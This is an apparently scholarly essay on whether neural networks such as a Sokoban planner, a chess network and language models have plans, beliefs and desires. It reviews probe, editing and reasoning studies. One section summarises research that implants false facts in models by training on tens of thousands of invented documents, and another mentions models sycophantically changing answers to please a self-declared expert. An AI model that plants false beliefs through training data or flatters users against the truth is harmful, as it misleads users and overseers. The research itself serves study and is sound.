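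Bush and colleagues combined the predictions for all the squares and found that the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one puzzle, the network first planned to push a box along the shortest route, through a corridor, which would have blocked the way to another box. Over the next few rounds of computation, it replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. The plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

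To test whether the plans controlled what the player did, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as the way to go. An intervention counted as a success if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes.

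| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player's route, trained probes** | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| **Player's route, untrained probes** | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| **Box's route, trained probes** | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| **Box's route, untrained probes** | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for the player's route are strong in every layer, but those for the box's route are much stronger in the third layer than in the first, where even untrained probes succeeded nearly a third of the time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mostly from watching examples like the corridor one.

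Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly filled this gap by studying the connections inside a similar network. They found that certain units directly store the directions in which boxes and the player will move. Erasing what these units had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other units. These units outnumbered the others, but erasing only as many of them as there were other units still caused a drop of 41.3%.

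They also found that the plans grow through connections that extend a route by one square in the direction a push would move the box, so these connections contain part of a model of the game. When a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, and another route can then replace it. This is a simple way to evaluate a plan, and it is hard to describe as a set of stored responses to particular boards.

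In 2026, Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a Sokoban-playing network to groups of AI agents and asked them whether it planned. The agents couldn't see the earlier results, but on average they rediscovered 75.8% of what Bush and colleagues had found. They did best on the findings from probes. They missed the search from both ends, which isn't much evidence against it, since Taufeeque and colleagues had traced it in the network's connections. (Chung worked on both studies, so this isn't a fully independent check.)

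### When the plan loses

A network can also work out a good plan and not follow it. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues showed that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero looks ahead in its internal activity. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this work to longer sequences and alternative moves.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 chess puzzles in which the network's middle layers picked the winning move but its final output was a different one. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions. The winning move usually involved giving up a piece, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers altered the network's activity to weaken its preference for safety, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

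The network's choice looks more like a learned response overriding a plan than a desire for safety outweighing a desire to win. The network also estimates the chance of winning from any position, and in 97% of these puzzles its estimate was higher after the move it rejected. Hardwick's participants similarly pressed the key they had practised when they were short of time. This also means that we can't predict what a system will do just by finding a plan inside it.

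Leela's network is a difficult case for Butlin too. The part that chooses moves learns by supervised training to match the results of a separate search program, which makes it rather like the copy of DQN that he says isn't an agent. But the search program uses the network to decide which moves to examine, so what the network has learned affects what it learns from next. It isn't obvious whether we should look at each adjustment or the whole cycle when we ask if the learning was sensitive to later consequences.

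### Does reward give an agent anything to want?

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that reward gives an agent desires. Reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the agent. Engineers can switch it off after training, and the agent will behave as before. On this view, an agent need not want the reward that explains its behaviour, just as a toad doesn't want its ancestors to have survived, though their survival explains why it snaps. Rusanen and colleagues add that the rule that assigns rewards is in a technical sense external to the agent, which can influence its rewards only by acting.

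The objection seems right about reward, but an agent could want something else. Evolution shaped people's appetites because eating kept their ancestors alive, but people usually eat because they want the food. In the agent with forward search, the stored worth of the first food does much of what a desire does. Changing it from 10 to 0 changes how the agent acts but not what it knows about the maze. The agent with cached values has nothing like this, so the objection is much stronger against it.

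Dretske would disagree, because he identified a pure desire with a tendency to learn whatever leads to a certain result. The agent with cached values has this tendency only during training. On his view, it would stop wanting anything when training ended, yet go on behaving in the same way. That is hard to accept if desires are supposed to explain what an agent does now. Butlin avoids the problem because he claims only that trained agents have goals, and he says he doesn't mean "goal" in the sense that separates goal-directed behaviour from habit.

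Others may think that a desire has to involve feeling, such as pleasure at getting what one wants. A devaluation test can't show whether a program feels anything. But the same objection would apply to a program that passed every test of behaviour, so it isn't specific to learning from reward.

The Sokoban network is harder to classify than either agent in the maze. During training, each step reduced its reward by 0.1, so if its planning units represented expected reward, they would be less active for longer routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they aren't. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because routes grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one. The network therefore isn't guided by a copy of its training reward, and the researchers describe what guides it as a value it has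 learned for itself.

But the same units represent where a box will go and make the network push it there. This makes them pushmi-pullyu representations in Millikan's sense, and they seem closest to her example of a man's intention to see his dentist. They are more flexible than a chick's response to its mother's call, since Bush and colleagues found that the network changed its plans when walls appeared or disappeared mid-puzzle. That experiment tested what the network represents about its surroundings, but not whether it could use this information for a different goal.

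Sokoban doesn't provide an ordinary devaluation test, because the targets never lose their value. Researchers might be able to create one by changing only the connections that start a route at each target, so that routes start at some other kind of square. If the network still planned sensible routes to the new squares, avoiding walls and dead ends, its knowledge of how boxes move would be separable from its goal. If it pushed boxes around aimlessly, we would have some reason to think that it had learned only a single skill.

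## Do language models have internal states that work as beliefs in inference?

The Sokoban network uses its representations of boxes and walls only to play Sokoban. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about almost anything, so they have many more opportunities to combine the information inside them. But when a model writes "Paris is in France", it may just be continuing a sentence in the most common way. To find out whether models do more than this, researchers have looked inside them for signs of truth and falsehood. They have also given models new facts and checked what else changes.

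### What a language model does and what a probe measures

Given the words "New Orleans is in", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A good model makes "Louisiana" likely and "banana" very unlikely. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then updates these lists over many layers. In every layer, it first adds information from earlier tokens to each list, then passes the list through a small neural network. It computes the prediction from the final list for the last token, so anything that affects the prediction must do so through that list. To write a longer text, the system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

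Most of a language model's training works like that of AlexNet, the network that sorts photographs, except that the correct answer is the next token in existing text. Companies then train the model further on ratings of its answers, which makes it better at conversation.

The first stage of training doesn't directly reward truth. Some critics conclude that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people still track the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, keeping track of where cities are is a good way to predict sentences about cities. This reply shows only that models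 could represent truth.

To check, researchers can train probes, like the ones that found plans in the Sokoban network, to classify statements as true or false from a model's activity. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the statement as true if the total is high enough. The weights define a *truth direction*, and the further the activity lies in that direction, the higher the total. If the probe succeeds on new statements, the activity contains information that correlates with their truth, though the model may not use it.

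### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What a model's representation of truth must do | What we expect of a person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Be mostly right about things the model should have learned | They are mostly true, at least on plain matters |
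| **Coherence** | Give answers that fit together across negation, rewording and combinations with "and" | They are roughly consistent and don't depend on wording |
| **Uniformity** | Work the same way for cities, numbers and people | Believing is the same attitude whatever it is about |
| **Use** | Help to determine what the model writes | They guide what the person does |

The accuracy requirement follows Davidson, who thought we can make sense of a stranger's beliefs only by assuming that most of them are true. Accuracy also matters because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. Coherence is useful because researchers can test it without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. The requirement that the representation also work for combinations of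 sentences resembles the generality constraint.

Uniformity has the least support from theories of human belief, many of which don't require internal representations at all. Herrmann and Levinstein want it partly because, if one direction works for every topic, researchers can use it to find out what a model represents about questions they can't answer themselves.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change that representation. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the model's internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was presumably using that representation to answer.

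A model could meet all four standards without making any inferences. Suppose it stored a separate tag for each of a million sentences, and the tags were correct, consistent, in one format and useful for writing answers, but no tag had produced another. Coherence requires only that a model's representations be consistent with each other, whereas Stich's inferential integration requires some of them to produce others. So we also need tests in which a model gets one piece of information and has to work out another.

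### From a board game to a truth direction

The best-known early evidence came from Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's pieces. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. The model still mostly predicted legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. Probes could identify from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

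Li's group then altered the activity so that it represented a piece of the other colour on a square, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model represented the board and that its moves depended on what it represented. Still, a probe's results depend on the labels used to train it. Friedman and Duede note in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that probes give very different results if researchers label squares by whose turn it is rather than as black or white.

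Researchers have found it harder to identify a representation of truth in language models than a representation of a game board. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy. Their data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but none with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't help.

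In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this by finding two signals in a model's activity. One depends only on whether the statement is true. The other is positive for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, and negative for the rest. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two signals, because they always agree on those statements. If the probe adds them and the first has strength 1, the table shows the results when the second has strength 2 and when it has strength 0.5.

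| Statement | Second signal strong | Second signal weak |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |

If totals above zero count as true, the probe gets both negated sentences wrong in the first case and right in the second. The second signal seems to track whether Paris and the country go together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". That looks like association, since "there is no salt" also makes people think of pepper.

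The 32-layer model studied most closely in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) seems to represent whether a sentence's words go together at earlier layers than whether the sentence is true. The paper trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities and measured how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is always the wrong way round. The probe was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4. On negated statements it scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, then did well in the middle layers. At layer 7, the signal for whether the words go together explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the signal for whether the sentence is true explained about 10%. The two were equal by layer 12, and the truth signal was larger after that.

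### How well models meet the standards in 2026

Later work has found more general truth directions. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a single direction to Qwen3-32B and reports perfect scores on both affirmative and negated statements. It also tests the direction in 15 models, including some further trained on conflicting accounts of the world. The direction scored between 0.94 and 1 on statements that weren't used to fit it. But with a threshold that let through only 1% of false statements, it typically identified just half of the true ones. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a single direction also misses more relative to a full probe in models that can produce fewer of the facts.

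In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these usually worked on the others. But when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert, the probes scored only about 0.55. A probe trained on every kind of statement, including these changed answers, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain some very general truth directions and others that work for only one or a few subjects.

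Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activity along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds little exact agreement with the rules of probability. That alone is a weak reason to deny that models have beliefs, since people's beliefs don't follow those rules exactly either.

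More importantly, truth directions are weakest for statements that take some working out. In one test, Poulis and colleagues used sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities, which a model can check without counting, scored only 0.57 on these lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so information about the answer was present, but in a different form. Probes for arithmetic worked well on sums with one operation and much worse on sums with two or three. Poulis and colleagues tested fairly small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and point out that truth might be present in ways a linear probe can't detect.

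### Teaching a model something false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, gave a model false information and checked how far it spread. The 24 false claims ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

They tried three methods. The first was to put a persuasive message in the prompt. The second was *mechanistic editing*, which directly changes the connections that link a subject to a fact about it. The third was to train the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the false claim for granted.

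Slocum's group measured spread with tasks that didn't ask about the claim itself. They asked the model trained on a false baking temperature to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. To challenge the models, they told a model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used a truth probe trained on ordinary facts.

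| Method | Spreads to related questions | Survives challenge | Truth probe classifies it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| **Mechanistic editing** | Rarely | Rarely | Less often |
| **Training on documents** | Usually | Usually | Usually |

All three methods did worse on claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the one about gravity. Longer reasoning hardly affected claims that a model had learned from documents. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

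Not all of these results are evidence of inference. For each claim, Slocum's group wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, including some of its consequences, and based the documents on that description. If a document mentioned that bakeries have special safety rules because their ovens are so hot, the model could repeat this without inferring it. The bakery's maintenance budget is better evidence, because it is several steps away from the claim. A stricter test would be to train the model without any document that mentions a particular consequence and see whether it still reached that consequence.

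The claim about gravity affected only some of the model's answers. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as a mistake when asked to find errors in a text containing it. This is a bit like David Lewis's inconsistent beliefs about the streets of Princeton, which survived because he used them on different occasions. Lewis noticed the conflict and corrected it, but this experiment doesn't show whether the model would do the same.

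Slocum's group also looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from real facts. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model, added 20 subjects they hadn't changed, and trained probes on these 60 subjects, leaving out a different one each time. The probes detected most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones the model had learned from documents. The probes might have detected the rest for reasons unrelated to belief, such as the invented documents containing more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

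### What follows from an edited fact?

Other experiments change a single fact and check specific consequences. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who the musician Prince's sibling is. After the change, a model should give the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. It should also name the new sibling when asked about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded that label. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

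Models often fail these tests. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results for two models that fill in missing words in any order instead of always predicting the next one. After successful edits, one model got 33% of the logical consequences right and the other got 50%. These figures are very rough because they come from nine and eight edited facts, but they agree with what Slocum's group found about mechanistic editing in an ordinary language model.

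An edit may change one way a model retrieves a fact and leave others unchanged, so we can't yet conclude that a model's facts don't combine. If a surgeon could make Ana say "Lyon" whenever someone asked for the capital of France, but she still planned trips to Paris to see the French parliament, we would think the surgeon had changed her answer and not her belief, rather than that her ordinary beliefs were isolated. The better results from training on documents support this reading.

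### Facts that work in one direction

A model can learn in training that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and still fail to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a valid reversal may require changing the relation as well as swapping the names. For example, if Ana is taller than Maria, the reversal is that Maria is shorter than Ana.

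A fairly simple explanation is that a model trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" learns to make her name more probable after his. This does not train it to predict his name from hers. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) reports that the problem has appeared in models of every size.

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data for a billion-parameter model, and its success on reversed questions rose from almost zero to 50%. But a model that answers in both directions may not have learned one fact that it can use both ways. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and ask a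 model to fill them in. These methods worked only if the training required the model to predict the name it would later have to produce. Internal activity also suggested that the model had stored the two directions separately.

This is strong evidence that training on a sentence doesn't automatically give a model something like the belief that the sentence expresses. A woman who believes that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer might not think of him when she hears his mother's name, just as many people can't think of a word ending in "-eny". But she has a single piece of information that is hard to recall from one of the two names, whereas the models seem to have stored only half of what they needed. The same models can easily reverse a sentence in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they store during training, not their ability to draw inferences from a sentence they are reading.

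### Two steps without writing anything down

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the clearest view of a model combining facts in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". To find out how, they built a more readable copy of the model from 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their findings by changing activity inside the original model.

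In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed those features, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

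The replacement is the most convincing part. The Dallas in the sentence hadn't changed, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would have given the same answer as before. (There was also a direct link of this kind, which worked alongside the two steps.)

The model's answer, Austin, depends on the relation in the question as well as on the state. Without the features for "capital", the Texas features lead to a different output. The same representation can therefore contribute to different answers. A single chain of associations from Dallas to Texas to Austin, like the one that might link a tone to a light and the light to food in a rat, doesn't explain this. The inference is still simple, and it doesn't show that the model could handle "or" or "not" in the same way.

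Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the sentences they tried, and chose to present successes. Their example shows that a model can reason this way, but not how often it does. To measure how often, researchers have to rule out shortcuts. A model can give the right host country for the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born just because her name often appears near "United States". Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions where the name and the answer might have appeared together in training.

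*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses invented facts to avoid the problem. Models including GPT-4o learned the two facts in each pair separately, then had to combine them without writing out any steps. They failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and they had learned the other in ordinary training. When the models could write out their reasoning, they did well even with two invented facts.

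Newer models are better at combining facts they already know. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked models to answer immediately questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right. An older model, Claude Opus 4, got 31% and 7%. Few texts can have connected Tesla's age at death with radon, the correct answer, so shortcuts are unlikely to explain many of these answers.

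When models fail, they have often completed the first step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes evidence that a model can retrieve the intermediate answer, such as Texas, without its later layers using it. This could happen because a model has a fixed number of layers, so if it finds Texas too late, there may be no layer left that can look up the capital. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models always take the steps in this order.

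### How much should the failures count?

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a common argument against attributing mental states to language models. Its proponents hold that a model with some ability should succeed whenever that ability is all it needs. Models sometimes fail in such cases, so proponents doubt that they had the ability, much as a tutor would doubt a student who passes only her own arithmetic tests.

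They reply that a failure may have another cause. Models have been bad at counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's.

This seems to be a good reply about two-step questions. A model that can combine two facts when it writes out the steps, but not without writing, stores those facts in a form that can be combined, much as a person may need to write down the first part of a long multiplication. Ana, by contrast, could never write down her stored grammar. In this respect, a model's stored facts are more like beliefs than like subdoxastic states, even if the model can combine them only in writing.

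The reply works less well for the reversal curse. There, models fail because training gave them a one-way link, not because something is interfering with an ability they have.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A probe can find a truth direction that the model does not use. Ying and colleagues tested this by pushing a model's activity along different directions while it compared a correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as two names of people. Directions for particular subjects made the correct answer an average of about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, while the most general direction made it about 7% less likely. The direction that best fits Herrmann and Levinstein's idea of uniformity therefore failed their test for use.

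Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the narrower ones, which are what actually influence the model. If so, a model could have states that work as beliefs about cities and others that work as beliefs about arithmetic, without one signal for truth in general. This is compatible with theories of human belief, which don't require the brain to mark every belief in the same way. But even the narrower directions had small effects, changing the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. The swap from Texas to California is better evidence that a model uses an internal state, because it produced a specific new answer that made sense.

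Some evidence also suggests that information about truth is lost before a model answers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that identified true statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of a small model, although the information was harder to read in later layers. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even though its earlier layers had separated true from false. This may be comparable to Sandmann's chess network, which found a winning move and then didn't play it.

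### Truth, or what people usually write?

A truth probe may detect something other than truth. Most true sentences about cities are also common in writing, widely accepted and easy to look up. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a probe could be tracking any of these properties, because researchers can train it only on statements whose truth they are sure of. Coherence doesn't show that a model tracks truth rather than popular opinion, because popular opinion is also fairly consistent.

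Training on 40,000 documents about hot ovens changes both the text a model has been trained on and what it represents as true, so implanted claims don't completely separate the two either. The same difficulty arises with people, since most of them believe that Paris is in France only because others have said so. We don't conclude that they represent only what people say about Paris.

The difference shows up when someone can work out an answer that nobody has told them. If a particular sum wasn't in a model's training data, the model can't rely on popular opinion to answer it. The Othello results are convincing for the same reason, since the model tracked the board in games that weren't in its training data. Truth probes have done less well on new problems, as the ones that Poulis and colleagues tried struggled with longer sums. Future probes may do better, perhaps by using activity from several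 layers. Until they do, it is safer to say that probes find information related to truth than that they find whether the model itself treats each statement as true.

### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede's main worry is that probes can't distinguish believing a claim from merely *accepting* it. They follow the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom people accept a claim when they treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. A lawyer may take it for granted in court that her client is innocent and build a consistent defence on this, but she might not when deciding whether to lend him money. Her acceptance guides what she does and fits with other things she accepts, and people can accept claims about any subject, so a state of this kind could meet the same standards as a belief.

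Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell the two apart in a model, we therefore have to see how it behaves in many situations, which a probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't show.

The experiments with implanted claims seem to support their view of ordinary truth probes. Slocum's group found that these probes usually classified a false claim as true whether it came from a prompt or from training on documents. But the models behaved differently in conversation. A model with the claim in its prompt used it to write recipes but often dropped it when someone asked what it really thought, while a model that had learned the claim from documents usually stood by it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar difference.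 Training models specially to treat facts in the prompt as true worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still abandoned those facts when someone kept challenging them.

The probes used to look for any difference between implanted falsehoods and real facts don't solve this problem. They usually detected falsehoods that came from prompts, but they also detected many that models had learned from documents and continued to defend.

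However, standing by a claim isn't quite the same as believing it. In the debates, the second model pointed out real contradictions, which should sometimes change a believer's mind. Slocum's group counted resistance to these arguments as a sign of deeper belief, but for Friedman and Duede, a state that no evidence could change would be a poor candidate for a belief.

A better test would change the evidence and the stakes separately. Researchers could tell the model given the false baking temperature that a cake is for practice, then that it is for a wedding. If it recommends 450°F for the practice cake but 350°F for the wedding cake, it is acting on the claim only when a mistake would matter little. They could then keep the occasion the same and show it reports of cakes that burned at 450°F. If the model believes the claim, these reports should make it less confident, even if nobody tells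 it to reconsider.

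## Do language models act on beliefs and desires?

Someone who believes it will rain answers questions about rain correctly and, if she wants to stay dry, also takes an umbrella. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence about action inconclusive. They point out that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires stable dispositions to act as well as inner representations.

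### Are models stable enough to have goals?

A language model can only produce text, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this is much reason to doubt that it acts on beliefs and desires. Engineers have connected models to robot arms, and a person who interacted with the world only through text messages could still have beliefs and desires. Models can also do a lot with text. A coding agent, which is a language model with access to files and other software, can divide a large programming job into parts, write the code, run tests and change its plan when a test fails.

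But three things make it harder to say that such an agent has desires. The user sets its goal. It starts each session with no memory of the last, so it doesn't build up lasting beliefs. And its behaviour depends on its original training, later training, the company's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority.

The first two points seem weak. A soldier's orders come from someone else, but she may still want to carry them out, and a man with severe amnesia has beliefs about the room he is in. The third is more serious because it could explain why a small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider the biggest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a guest always asked for tea when you said "What would you like?" and coffee when you said "What do you want?", you would doubt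 that he had a preference.

They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent answers are lies. The second reply needs independent support, because we could explain almost any inconsistency as an attempt to please someone.

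Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to answer for representationalists, who hold that beliefs are internal states that play the right roles, than for interpretationists like Dennett, who judge by behaviour. We have far less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but we can inspect everything inside a model.

### Starting from what models obviously do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think all this caution is unnecessary. Their argument is short:

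1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. It also makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes.
2. These abilities bring others with them. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
3. So ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

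They treat the first premise as a simple observation. We can tell that a neighbour has understood a question without examining her brain or choosing a theory of mind, and they see no reason to be stricter with ChatGPT. On the second premise, they hold that seeing an action is strong evidence of an intention, though other evidence could in principle outweigh it. They don't claim that the links in this premise hold by definition. They also warn against treating mistakes as evidence that there is no mind, since small children make things up and wander off in the middle of conversations too.

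Cappelen and Dever seem right about mistakes. But when we observe that a neighbour has understood a question, we rely on long experience of what else people who answer questions can do. A pocket calculator correctly answers any number of sums, and we don't conclude that it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the calculator doesn't understand the questions, but they would then have to explain what understanding adds. The obvious answer is some of the further abilities that the second premise was meant to establish. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT has no intentions could also use the same links in reverse to conclude that it doesn't answer questions the way people do.

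### Predicting one answer from another

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well a model's answers fit together. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease. That estimate should affect the probability it reports, whether it recommends a test and which bets it would accept. An observer should therefore be able to infer the estimate from some of these answers and use it to predict the others.

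Smolin and Wilder asked nine models for 16 outputs on every case, with 500 cases in each of three domains. The cases in the first domain were patients from an American health survey, who might have chronic kidney disease. Those in the second came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, models had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

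| Type of output | Number | Example for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability report** | 3 | Give a number, choose a range, or choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| **Plain decision** | 1 | Should this patient have a screening test? |
| **Decision with a threshold** | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| **Bet** | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
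| **Decision with costs** | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as an unnecessary test |

The examples in the last three rows are equivalent decisions. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected gain from the bet is 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 20%. An agent that cares only about expected gains and losses should therefore switch from no to yes at 20% in all three. Smolin and Wilder varied the payoffs to produce thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

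They assumed that a model has one hidden degree of belief, *z*, about each case. For each yes-or-no decision, the probability *P* that the model says yes depends on *z* in this way:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α + β log(*z*/(1 − *z*))

They estimated α and β separately for each kind of decision. Together, these two numbers set the threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. β also determines how sharply the model switches between the two answers as *z* changes. They required β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, and the test would be uninformative.

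The table shows how often a model with a threshold of 20% would answer yes, for two values of β I chose for illustration.

| Degree of belief | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 31% | 8% |
| **20%** | 50% | 50% |
| **50%** | 80% | 98% |

Stronger models behaved more like the last column. Weaker models also output "yes" more often as *z* increased, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

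Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on about four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability reports, and then the reports from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and predictability broadly rose with general ability.

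The predictions also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the three domains and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three ways of presenting payoffs. The formula still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation for the best models, but it became much less accurate for weaker ones. Weaker models were often more reluctant to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent screening decision, while the strongest model showed almost no difference. These results weaken the objection about instability, at least for single decisions by strong models.

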